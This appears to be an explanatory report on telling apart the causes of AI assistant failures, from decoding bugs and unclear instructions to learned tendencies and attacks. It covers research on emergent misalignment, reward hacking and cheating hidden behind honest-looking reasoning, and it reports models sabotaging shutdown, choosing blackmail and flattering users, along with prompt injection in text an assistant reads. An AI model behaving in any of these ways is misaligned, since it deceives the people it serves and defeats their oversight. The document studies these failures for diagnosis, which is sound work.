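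More runs help with only some of these sources. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) notes that variation between items, prompt wordings and repeated runs shrinks as researchers average over more of each. Adding runs does not reduce the effect of the chosen model, temperature or scoring method unless researchers vary those too. An investigator who reran the folder request 10,000 times at one temperature would learn the failure rate at that temperature very precisely, but not whether another setting would have prevented the deletion.

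Comparing models can also show that they share an error, which rerunning a single model cannot. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, asked 16 language models to rate the teaching in transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons. They compared the ratings with those of trained human observers and with estimates of how much each teacher's pupils had learned. The models agreed with each other more than with the human observers. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the error in predicting pupils' progress, and much of the rest was common to all the models. Hardy and Kim call this error "misalignment", but they mean any mismatch between the ratings and the pupils' progress, not a disposition to act against anyone's intentions.

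Combining the models made the results worse, both when Hardy and Kim counted only unanimous ratings and when they gave more weight to models that scored better on tests of teaching knowledge. Averaging, by contrast, reduced the variance of o4-mini. The difference would make sense if the models share a bias, because their agreement would then reinforce the mistake. Hardy and Kim suspect that the cause is similar training data, which probably contained very few real classroom conversations. Estimates of what pupils learn from one teacher are also noisy, so some of the shared error may come from those estimates.

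An error shared by several models is still good evidence against chance. If five models each had an independent 1% chance of deleting Invoices on a given request, all five would delete it only once in 10 billion attempts. An investigator who saw all five delete it could set chance aside, and could also rule out a fault on one company's servers if the models ran on separate systems. But the models might have learned the same bad habit from similar data, or followed the same careless instruction or hidden command.

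## Experiments that test for learned tendencies, unclear instructions and attacks

To find out whether a failure comes from a model's training, its instructions or an attack, researchers change one suspected cause, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the failure goes away.

Holding everything else fixed is hard because removing a sentence from a prompt also changes the prompt's length and wording, and a model may react to those changes whatever the sentence meant. Suppose an assistant deletes Invoices in 30% of runs, and in only 12% once an investigator removes the standing instruction about old files. If rewording the instruction without changing its meaning lowers the rate to 14%, the meaning may account for only two of the 18 percentage points.

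In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam cases, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they only paraphrased a sentence, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant. They suggest using paraphrases much as drug trials use a placebo. With that comparison, only 5 of 120 tests still supported an earlier finding that language models respond to patients' demographics and writing style. But they still found clear gender bias when models matched biographies to occupations, so the comparison doesn't hide every real effect.

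An investigator can remove a suspected cause from a failing system or add it to a working one. Removing it tests whether the failure would have happened without it, which is what someone investigating an incident wants to know. But it is hard to remove one tendency from a model whose training took months, so most experiments on learned tendencies add one instead. These experiments can show that a kind of training produces a kind of misbehaviour, but not that it caused a particular incident, such as a deletion.

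### Instilling a tendency and tracing its spread

The best-known experiments of this kind use fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a fairly small set of examples. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as telling users to electrocute themselves. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment. It complicates diagnosis because an assistant that deletes the wrong folder might have acquired the tendency from training on a different subject.

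Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to produce the effect. They then tested the models for eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, using 3,202 items. They left out items on the same subject as the training data, because a model trained to give bad medical advice will give more of it.

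For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts, with good answers instead of bad ones. The controls showed almost no increase in misaligned behaviour. They were also fine-tuned on the same subject matter and tested with the same provocative questions, so none of these factors can explain the effect.

To compare behaviours that start from different rates, Domingues and colleagues express each change as a share of the room left for things to get worse:

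shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards, the shift is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. The table gives the average shift for five of the eight models and the change in their scores on ordinary tests of ability.

| Model | Average shift | Change in ability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
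| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

Some of the change in Ministral may be due to lost competence, which can look like misalignment when a wrong answer counts as a hallucination. But Gemma-3-4B lost almost as much competence and shifted less than half as far, so lost competence probably doesn't explain all of Ministral's change.

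The result for Qwen3.8-27B shows that a failed intervention does not rule out the suspected cause. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned each model by attaching small trainable modules to it, but Qwen's unusual design kept these modules from reaching much of the model. Qwen may be hard to corrupt, or the training may have missed the parts that mattered.

The usual test for emergent misalignment, a set of eight open questions, can miss a good deal of the harm caused by fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned on insecure code averaged 0.00 on those questions, but their shift in discrimination was 0.18.

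Other studies give reasons to be careful with these rates. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers with different judging models and slightly different cut-offs, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmless but odd material. Of its coherent answers, 5.88% were misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences and 4.52% after training on toilet humour. A 6% misalignment rate after training on insecure code may therefore have little to do with the code being insecure. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the data. Models had seemed to recover quickly after a little corrective training, but most of that recovery disappeared once the researchers controlled for answer length.

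Researchers also disagree about which models are susceptible. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and it was worse in larger ones. Domingues and colleagues saw no clear relationship with size, and their most affected model has only 14 billion parameters. The two studies used different models and measures, so neither refutes the other. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also found that models mastered the task they were training on before they became misaligned, so a developer who has kept copies of a model from different stages of training could test them to find out when a bad tendency appeared.

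Fine-tuning may partly bring out tendencies a model already had. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded the internal activity of models reading test questions before any fine-tuning, and could predict from it how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterwards. If fine-tuning does bring out existing tendencies, the fine-tuning data is only one of the distal causes, and earlier training is another.

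### Misalignment that starts with cheating

Training on insecure code is an artificial setup, but developers can also teach bad behaviour by accident. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on real training tasks, for example by passing coding tests without solving the problem, became misaligned in other ways. Here a specification gap produced a learned disposition that extended well beyond the cheating the faulty reward encouraged.

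Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B. They used reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that cheating was the reliable way to pass. Models that learned to cheat did so nearly 100% of the time by the end of training, and they scored higher on measures of misalignment, including a test in which an assistant can frame a human colleague to expand its role. Models trained on a version of the problems with the loopholes closed did not become more misaligned.

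In another condition, the training prompt included a statement that cheating was acceptable in this case. These models also cheated, but their misalignment scores were about the same as those of models that had never learned to cheat. The faulty reward alone was therefore not enough to produce the wider tendency, which also depended on how the training prompt presented the cheating. A developer who finds a loophole in a reward still has to test whether the model learned anything broader from it.

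Jose and Stastny then tried to supply the same excuse in advance, by training a model on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as useful. In interviews, the model spoke well of cheating and defended that view when challenged. Yet after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in the four runs with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 in the five without. If the documents had no effect, the four highest scores would all fall in the first group only 1 time in 126, or less than 1% of the time. A model's stated view of cheating is evidently a poor predictor of how learning to cheat will affect it.

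The effect is less dependable in other models. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained Olmo and GPT-OSS models on similar problems, with baselines in which cheating was impossible. Many models learned to cheat, but misalignment varied widely. One version of Olmo 7B framed the colleague in 65% of runs but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of general questions. A second version, trained the same way with a different random seed, framed the colleague in 39%. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* is a counterexample to any simple rule that cheating leads to serious misalignment.

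Golechha and colleagues also found that a common training penalty, which discourages a model from moving too far from its original behaviour, could hide the cheating. With the penalty, one model cheated while its written reasoning described solving the problem honestly, so an investigator who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the model passed by luck.

### Changing a trait inside the model

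Researchers can also intervene on a model directly while it runs. At each step, a model represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Some patterns in these numbers go with a trait such as honesty. If h is the list at some point in the model and v is the pattern, or direction, researchers can replace h with

h′ = h + αv

where α controls the strength. A positive α should make the trait stronger and a negative one should make it weaker. This is called steering.

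*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) applied activation steering to emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Steering the fine-tuned model towards honesty, using a direction taken from the original model, cut the rate to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another.

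However, this doesn't show that fine-tuning caused the misalignment by making the model less honest. On a separate honesty test, the original model scored 56.3%, the fine-tuned model 46.2%, and the steered models 79.4% and 74.6%. The steered models were therefore more honest than the original, yet they still gave misaligned answers to at least a fifth of the questions. Something other than lost honesty must account for much of the misalignment, and the extra honesty may be compensating for it.

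A stronger test removes a direction and checks that little else changes. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Arditi and colleagues, who found a direction that controls whether models refuse harmful requests. Removing it stopped the refusals and left scores on general tests close to normal.

Reading a trait from a model's activations without changing them gives weaker evidence. Gupta and colleagues ran two published deception detectors on honest text that resembles deception, such as sarcasm or a model's translation of someone else's lie, and the detectors often raised false alarms. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports signals that predicted cheating before a model began to cheat regularly. The signals also tracked misalignment on other tasks, but the paper describes that link as a correlation, not a complete causal account. A developer could use such signals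 to choose which models to examine first, but not to establish why an assistant deleted a folder.

### The dispute over models that resisted shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even after being told to allow the shutdown. Many people took this as a sign of a survival drive.

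Rajamanoharan and Nanda, at Google DeepMind, suspected that the instructions were unclear, because a model that allowed the shutdown could not finish the problems it had also been told to solve. They built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times.

| What the test told the model | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
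| Complying takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| To shut down only after the problems were finished | 100% |

With the clearest instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs. When a model complies in all of 1,000 runs, its true rate of resistance is probably below 0.3%. The threat of being wiped made no visible difference, which is hard to reconcile with a strong survival drive.

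The measure counted any action other than requesting the next problem as resistance, even saving work first, so the 93% in the table's first row is not a rate of sabotage. The clearest instructions also told the model to keep requesting problems, because some runs had failed when the model treated doing nothing as compliance. The rise from 84% to 100% therefore comes partly from explaining how to comply, not only from setting priorities. Palisade's own clearer instructions reduced resistance without ending it. In the DeepMind team's tests, Palisade's wording also worked less well than the team's own.

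Critics of the DeepMind account replied that it described the behaviour that worried them. Almost any task is harder to finish after a shutdown, so a model that pursues tasks has a reason to avoid shutdown, whether or not it values survival. An explicit instruction may suppress this avoidance in one setting but not in others. Defenders answered that a goal set by a prompt is much easier to control than one a model keeps across tasks. Both sides expected that a general reminder to follow the user's intent would not have been enough.

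That point of agreement suggests that two of the four causes were at work. The instructions didn't say what took priority, which is a specification gap. But a careful human employee would probably not tamper with a shutdown mechanism to finish a maths quiz, so the models' behaviour also needs explaining. A learned tendency to finish tasks would explain it, and one of the Palisade researchers has agreed that such a tendency was largely responsible. Clarifying the instructions showed that they mattered, but it couldn't rule out the tendency.

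Unclear instructions don't explain every such result. In fictional scenarios built by Anthropic, most models used blackmail to prevent their replacement, even when they had no stated goal and no conflict with the company other than the replacement. However, *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes work in which sentences of self-preservation reasoning had a negligible effect on how often a model chose blackmail.

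### Reading intent into behaviour

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Trainers reported impressive signing but had few controls against their own enthusiasm. The psychologist Herbert Terrace eventually recorded every exchange with a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence", a string of 16 signs, could also be explained more simply as repeated requests for an orange.

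Critics make four complaints about research on scheming: much of the evidence is anecdotal, many studies lack hypotheses and proper controls, it is unclear what would count as scheming, and researchers describe the results in language that implies beliefs and desires. For example, one study of chess counted unexpected moves as "hacking" because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent, though it might also just have played badly.

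Summerfield and colleagues' comment on conflicting goals applies directly to the shutdown tests. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, may waver between them, which would not seem sinister. Summerfield and colleagues argue that wavering between finishing a task and shutting down may be the same behaviour in a more frightening setting. They also compare a model in a fictional scenario to an actor, whose willingness to betray friends on stage is little evidence of what the actor would do in real life.

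The dessert comparison is a useful control that anyone could run. If a model disobeys a shutdown order much more often than an equally ambiguous order about desserts, the story is affecting its behavior, and that effect needs an explanation. The comparison with actors is less reassuring for assistants that can take real actions, because a model that mistakes a real situation for a game can still delete real files. The repair would be to improve its recognition of real situations rather than change its goals.

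Gupta and colleagues largely accept the criticism and respond with a scale of evidence. Behavioural evidence shows what a model does, functional evidence shows how this affects people or systems, and causal evidence shows why it happens. They don't think researchers need causal evidence before anyone acts. Behavioural evidence alone can justify monitoring or reporting incidents, but not a claim about what the model was trying to do. Opponents argue that waiting for better evidence delayed action on tobacco and fossil fuels. Gupta and colleagues reply that people can act on uncertain evidence without describing it as settled.

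*Scheming in the wild* (2026) concedes that many experiments show only that a model can scheme when prompted, not that it tends to, but still calls the behaviour concerning. Anthropic similarly warns that the failure rates in its own tests don't show how often models fail in ordinary use, because its researchers searched for scenarios that made models fail.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* notes that concerning behaviour often has benign explanations too. The research behind it, *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), measured how 12 features of a test environment, six strategic and six not, affected unsanctioned behaviour. This approach is more promising than arguing over transcripts. A strategic explanation becomes more likely if a model misbehaves more when it has something to gain, but confusion is the better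 guess if irrelevant details matter just as much.

### Contradictions in written specifications

Developers' behaviour specifications can contain the same kind of conflict as the shutdown prompt. One principle might require an assistant to complete tasks without needless questions, and another might require it to confirm before doing anything it can't undo. An assistant tidying Reports can't always follow both.

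*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) searches for conflicts in model specifications by comparing models. The researchers generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model has to favour one value over another, then collected answers from 12 leading models. They expected models to disagree more where the rules are unclear. In the scenarios with the most disagreement, models violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often.

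Disagreement is therefore a good way to find passages worth rereading, but it does not prove that a passage has a gap. If 2% of the scenarios on which models agreed produced violations, 10% to 26% of the disputed ones would, so most disputed scenarios would still produce none. Models can also disagree about a perfectly clear rule because companies train them differently. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that the problems appeared even among models trained on the same specification, which makes differences between companies' rules a less likely explanation.

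*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) notes that outsiders don't know which version of a specification a developer used to train a given model. OpenAI also says its models may depart from its published specification. A disputed answer may therefore reflect an old rule or incomplete training. Agreement between models can also mislead, because models with similar training data may all fill a real gap in the specification the same way.

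A more direct test would be to rewrite the disputed passage, give both versions to the same model in its prompt, and compare the answers. If the clearer version ends the disagreement, the wording was at least part of the cause. If the model keeps deleting without asking even when the rule plainly forbids it, the developer has to look for the cause in training.

### What a successful attack shows

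An attacker also intervenes on a model, to make it fail. A successful attack may mean that the model has a bad disposition, that the system lacks a defence, or neither. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's current taxonomy of attacks. It classifies them by the stage of the system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. These categories describe the attack rather than the fault in the model, but they help in interpreting a successful attack.

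The stage at which an attack occurs matters most. An attack that corrupts training data, as in the warfarin experiment, leaves a learned tendency, so it causes later failures only indirectly. Ordinary tests may miss such a tendency. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which measures against emergent misalignment left models that passed standard evaluations but still misbehaved in certain contexts.

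An attack on a finished assistant is harder to interpret. Suppose a line hidden in text the assistant is reading makes it delete Invoices in 60% of runs. An investigator could replace that line with a harmless request, such as adding a date to a file name. If the assistant follows the harmless request in 60% of runs too, it probably fails to separate the user's instructions from the text it is reading. It lacks a defence that better training or software outside the model could supply. If it follows the harmless request in only 5% of runs, a disposition to delete becomes the better explanation.

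A successful attack by a capable attacker can provide almost no evidence about the assistant's disposition. An assistant that fails on 1% of attempts will almost certainly fail at least once for someone who can try 500 times. That may justify limiting the number of attempts, but it is hardly evidence that the assistant tends to obey attackers. Similarly, an attacker who can study a model's internals may find an input that no ordinary user would write.

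Sometimes the fault is in the security of the user's account, not in the assistant. If an intruder takes over the account and asks the assistant to delete Invoices, a well-behaved assistant might reasonably do so.

When an attack induces a failure, the classification should record both whether the failure would have happened without the attack and what the attack exploited. That may be a planted disposition, an existing one, a missing defence or nothing in the assistant. Labelling the failure only as an "attack" would lead a developer to block one attacker without fixing the weakness that others could exploit.

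### What each test can rule out

An intervention usually gives clearer evidence when the failure continues than when it stops. If an investigator removes a suspicious document and the assistant still deletes Invoices at the same rate, the document was not necessary for the deletions. If the deletions stop, there may still be several possible explanations.

| Change | Conclusion if the failure continues at the same rate | Explanations left if it stops |
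|---|---|---|
| Clarify the instruction | The unclear wording was not necessary | Specification gap, or a disposition that clear instructions override |
| Remove hostile text | That text was not necessary | An attack alone, or an attack that exploited a disposition |
| Retrain with a corrected reward | The reward was not necessary, or retraining did not undo its effect | A disposition from that reward, or one from elsewhere that the new training suppressed |
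| Steer towards caution | The change was too weak, or caution doesn't affect this failure | A disposition, or any other cause that extra caution can offset |

Each test also needs repeated runs before and after the change, since a decoding accident would probably disappear on a rerun anyway.

Unclear instructions and learned tendencies are the hardest pair to tell apart, because a clearer instruction can fix a failure that came from either. Giving the same unclear instruction to people can help. If an assistant deletes the Invoices folder when told to remove any file that nobody has opened for a year, and several office workers do the same, the instruction is at fault. If the workers all leave the folder alone or ask first, the instruction may still need rewriting, but something else also led the assistant to read it that way. Safety researchers seldom make this comparison. In a review that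 Gupta and colleagues cite, eight of nine safety benchmarks had no human baseline.

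## What published investigations of assistant failures found

Companies seldom publish enough evidence to show why an assistant failed. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each published such evidence for at least one failure that many users had noticed. They traced the failures to faulty servers, rewards used in training and an altered system prompt. Early guesses about the causes, including some of the companies' own, were often wrong or incomplete.

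### Claude's worse answers in August 2025

In early August 2025, some users complained that Claude, Anthropic's assistant, was giving worse answers, and some suspected the company of quietly serving a weaker model to save money. Anthropic denied this in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) and attributed the complaints to three separate faults in the systems that run its models. According to *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, engineers had found and resolved two faults by 9 September. Three days later they found that one of the two also affected another model, and the postmortem, published on 17 September, described three faults.

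The first fault sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread traffic across its servers, which made the fault much worse. In the worst hour, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first one, so some users got poor answers throughout a conversation while others noticed nothing. Anthropic doesn't explain why those servers handled short requests badly.

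The second fault came from a wrong setting on some of the company's TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in the middle of English answers, and obvious syntax errors in code.

The third fault was in the step that chooses each token. Claude's software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and draws only from those. This method, called top-p sampling, keeps out nonsensical continuations. Ranking is complicated because each model is spread over many chips, so Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find the most probable tokens. This approximation was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable tokens.

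In December 2024, engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. The models computed probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, had switched some steps to 32 bits to save time. Different steps could then give different results for which token was most probable, and that token was dropped from the list. The engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround because they thought they no longer needed it. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in the approximate ranking, which sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes.

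In the folder case, such a bug could make the software pick the two dots that lead to Invoices. Suppose again that the name of the duplicates folder has a probability of 90%, another subfolder of Reports has 9%, and the two dots have 1%. With a threshold of 0.99, the first two tokens already reach it, so correctly working software never picks the two dots. If the bug drops the most likely token from the ranking and the software rescales the other two, the subfolder gets 90% and the two dots get 10%. The resulting command would still look fluent, with no stray characters to reveal the fault.

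The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether the engineers had turned on their debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The best evidence for the diagnosis is a short program that reproduced the error on a TPU and gave the right result on an ordinary processor. Anthropic shared the program with the engineers responsible for the compiler and switched to an exact ranking, which is slightly less efficient.

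Anthropic took 30 days to begin fixing the first fault, partly because its tests barely detected it. If 0.8% of the questions in a 500-question test went to the wrong servers, only four would be affected. Even if Claude failed all four, its score would fall by less than one percentage point. If Claude normally gets 80% of the questions right, chance alone typically moves its score by about 1.8 points. Claude also often recovers from isolated mistakes, which can hide a fault. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change in traffic.

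In InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the commenter Mike Hearn criticised an apparent lack of unit tests, which check that one small piece of code gives the right answer. The criticism seems fair, because comparing the approximate ranking with an exact one at many batch sizes would have tested the faulty step directly, whereas benchmark questions test the whole system at once.

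All three faults count as decoding accidents because they changed how the servers computed text without changing the models. The second and third never appeared on Amazon's or Google's platforms, which also offer Claude. If training had taught a model to insert Thai characters, customers there should have seen them too. The diagnosis is less certain for Sonnet 4, because engineers couldn't reproduce the ranking bug in that model and undid the change as a precaution.

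### GPT-4o's flattery

An April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users. More seriously, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

One early guess outside OpenAI was that the system prompt had caused the flattery. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the repair. The first contained an instruction to match the user's "vibe", and the second contained one to avoid flattery. But OpenAI had changed the prompt as an emergency measure on the Sunday night after the release, before it began restoring the previous model on Monday. Comparing the two prompts therefore shows how OpenAI tried to fix the flattery, but not necessarily what caused it.

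OpenAI also expanded its explanation over a few days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its later, fuller account described several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that these changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

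OpenAI often tests such changes separately before combining them. A calculation with invented scores shows how this can miss a problem. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' approval gives the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If w is the weight on approval, the total is

total = (1 − w) × main reward + w × approval

| Weight on approval, w | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
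|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 0.4 | 6.8 | 7.2 |

If two changes each add 0.2 to the weight on approval, the honest answer still scores higher after either change alone. With both changes, the flattering answer scores higher, so training makes flattery more common.

OpenAI's checks before release gave mixed results. The model generally did well on automated tests of behaviour, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured flattery. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. The trial was poorly suited to detecting flattery because, like the new reward, it measured users' approval. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

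*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a less favorable account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Before the release, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the new version too eager to validate users and keep conversations going, and had created an internal messaging channel to discuss the problem. One advantage of the new version was that users were more likely to come back every day. After the release, OpenAI teams concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

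Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that the restored version, from March, was too flattering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained about "the last couple of" updates, which included the March version. The rollback therefore supports the claim that the April update made the flattery worse, but the tendency was already there. OpenAI's fuller account describes the restored version only as more balanced.

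The flattery was a learned disposition caused by a specification gap. The gap was in the reward, since OpenAI's written Model Spec already discouraged flattery. The flattery was also misalignment. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman that the model clearly had different goals from those the company wanted, and warned that telling a model not to flatter might only teach it to avoid noticeable flattery. OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and let behaviour problems block a release.

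### The goblins

OpenAI's models later developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors, which looked much more like a glitch. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company found the cause.

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI measured this only because users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of these creatures asked colleagues to include them in a check of verbal tics. The increase didn't seem alarming, but the mentions became much more common with GPT-5.4 a few months later, and the company investigated again.

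Staff first looked at where the words appeared. If the models had picked up a fashion from the internet, the goblins should have been spread fairly evenly. Instead, 66.7% of the mentions came from responses in the "Nerdy" personality, a style that users could select, which made up only 2.5% of all responses. Per response, Nerdy produced about 78 times as many goblins as the rest of ChatGPT:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

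Chance can't plausibly explain such a difference. The model may just have been following the Nerdy system prompt, which told it to be playful and to acknowledge the strangeness of the world, or training for the personality may have taught it a habit.

OpenAI examined the training by comparing answers to the same task with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for the answers with creature words. If creature words had no effect on the reward, this would happen in about half of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets. If there were 21, the 76.2% would be 16 of them, and chance alone would produce 16 or more about 1.3% of the time. The same percentage across more datasets would be stronger evidence.

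Even so, the words themselves may not have affected the reward, because answers that mentioned goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word in the same answer and scoring it again would have been a better test.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it didn't directly explain goblin mentions when the prompt was absent. OpenAI therefore tracked mentions during training, with and without the prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. This suggests the habit had spread beyond the setting where it was rewarded, as bad behaviour did in the experiments with insecure code.

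OpenAI thinks a feedback loop then strengthened the model's habit of mentioning goblins. Some rewarded answers contained goblins, the model produced more of them, and developers used some of its output as examples for further training. The training examples for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins. A further search found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons too, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

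When OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, GPT-5.4 used creature words less, so the personality's prompt played a part. But GPT-5.5 never had that personality and still used the words more than GPT-5.4, which is the best evidence that the habit had become part of the models. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction against goblins to Codex as a stopgap. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. OpenAI hasn't reported repeating the training without the reward and with everything else unchanged, which would be the most decisive test.

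The goblin jokes belong in the same class as the flattery. OpenAI wanted a playful style, its reward favoured these jokes, and the model acquired a disposition to make them. The habit technically meets the definition of misalignment, though it was so harmless that it hardly counts as a failure. But if the engineers had dismissed it as a glitch, they might have searched the serving software for a fault and kept training new models on the same jokes.

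### Grok's altered system prompt

In May 2025, users of the social network X asked Grok about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service, and got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa. The technology investor Paul Graham thought it looked like "buggy behavior" from a recent patch. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, got a similar reply to a photograph from a dog show. According to Newsday (2025), Golbeck reasoned that someone had probably hard-coded the response and made a mistake that triggered it too often, because chatbots usually vary their answers and these kept making nearly identical points.

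According to SpaceDaily, Grok told one user that its creators had instructed it to address the topic. This reply was weak evidence by itself, because a chatbot can make up an instruction as well as repeat one from its system prompt.

xAI then announced that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI restored the previous prompt, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), and the replies stopped. It also promised to publish its prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

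The timing and sameness of the replies are convincing evidence that the prompt was the proximate cause, but the failure is harder to place in one of the four classes. If a rogue employee deliberately made Grok push a political message, this was adversarial induction by an insider. If someone with authority wanted Grok to give that response only when users asked about South Africa, and worded the instruction badly, it was a specification gap. The classification depends largely on whether the change really was "unauthorized", which outsiders cannot check.

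The Decoder also doubted that the prompt was xAI's only way of steering Grok. In tests in April, Grok had stopped naming Elon Musk and Donald Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. Further training or some other control could explain the change in Grok's answers.

xAI published more detailed evidence after Grok produced antisemitic posts in July 2025. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that a software update had brought back old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), xAI described experiments that removed parts of the instructions to see which were responsible. They picked out three lines, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people. In this case a software fault delivered bad instructions, and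 the model apparently followed them. Calling it a glitch would identify the update that needed reversing but leave out the wording that made it harmful.

### Whether odd behaviour pointed to the cause

| Failure | How it looked | Where or when it appeared | Most useful evidence | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's corrupted text | Odd | Certain hardware, after a change of settings | Reversing the change | Decoding accident |
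| Claude's misrouted requests | Ordinary poor answers | Certain servers | Routing records and dates | Decoding accident |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Exaggerated but fluent | New model version, milder in the previous one | Rollback and review of the rewards | Learned disposition, with a specification gap |
| Goblins | Odd | One personality, then elsewhere | Reward comparison and spread without the prompt | Learned disposition, with a specification gap |
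| Grok in May 2025 | Odd | After a change to the prompt | Change log and restored prompt | Specification gap or adversarial induction |

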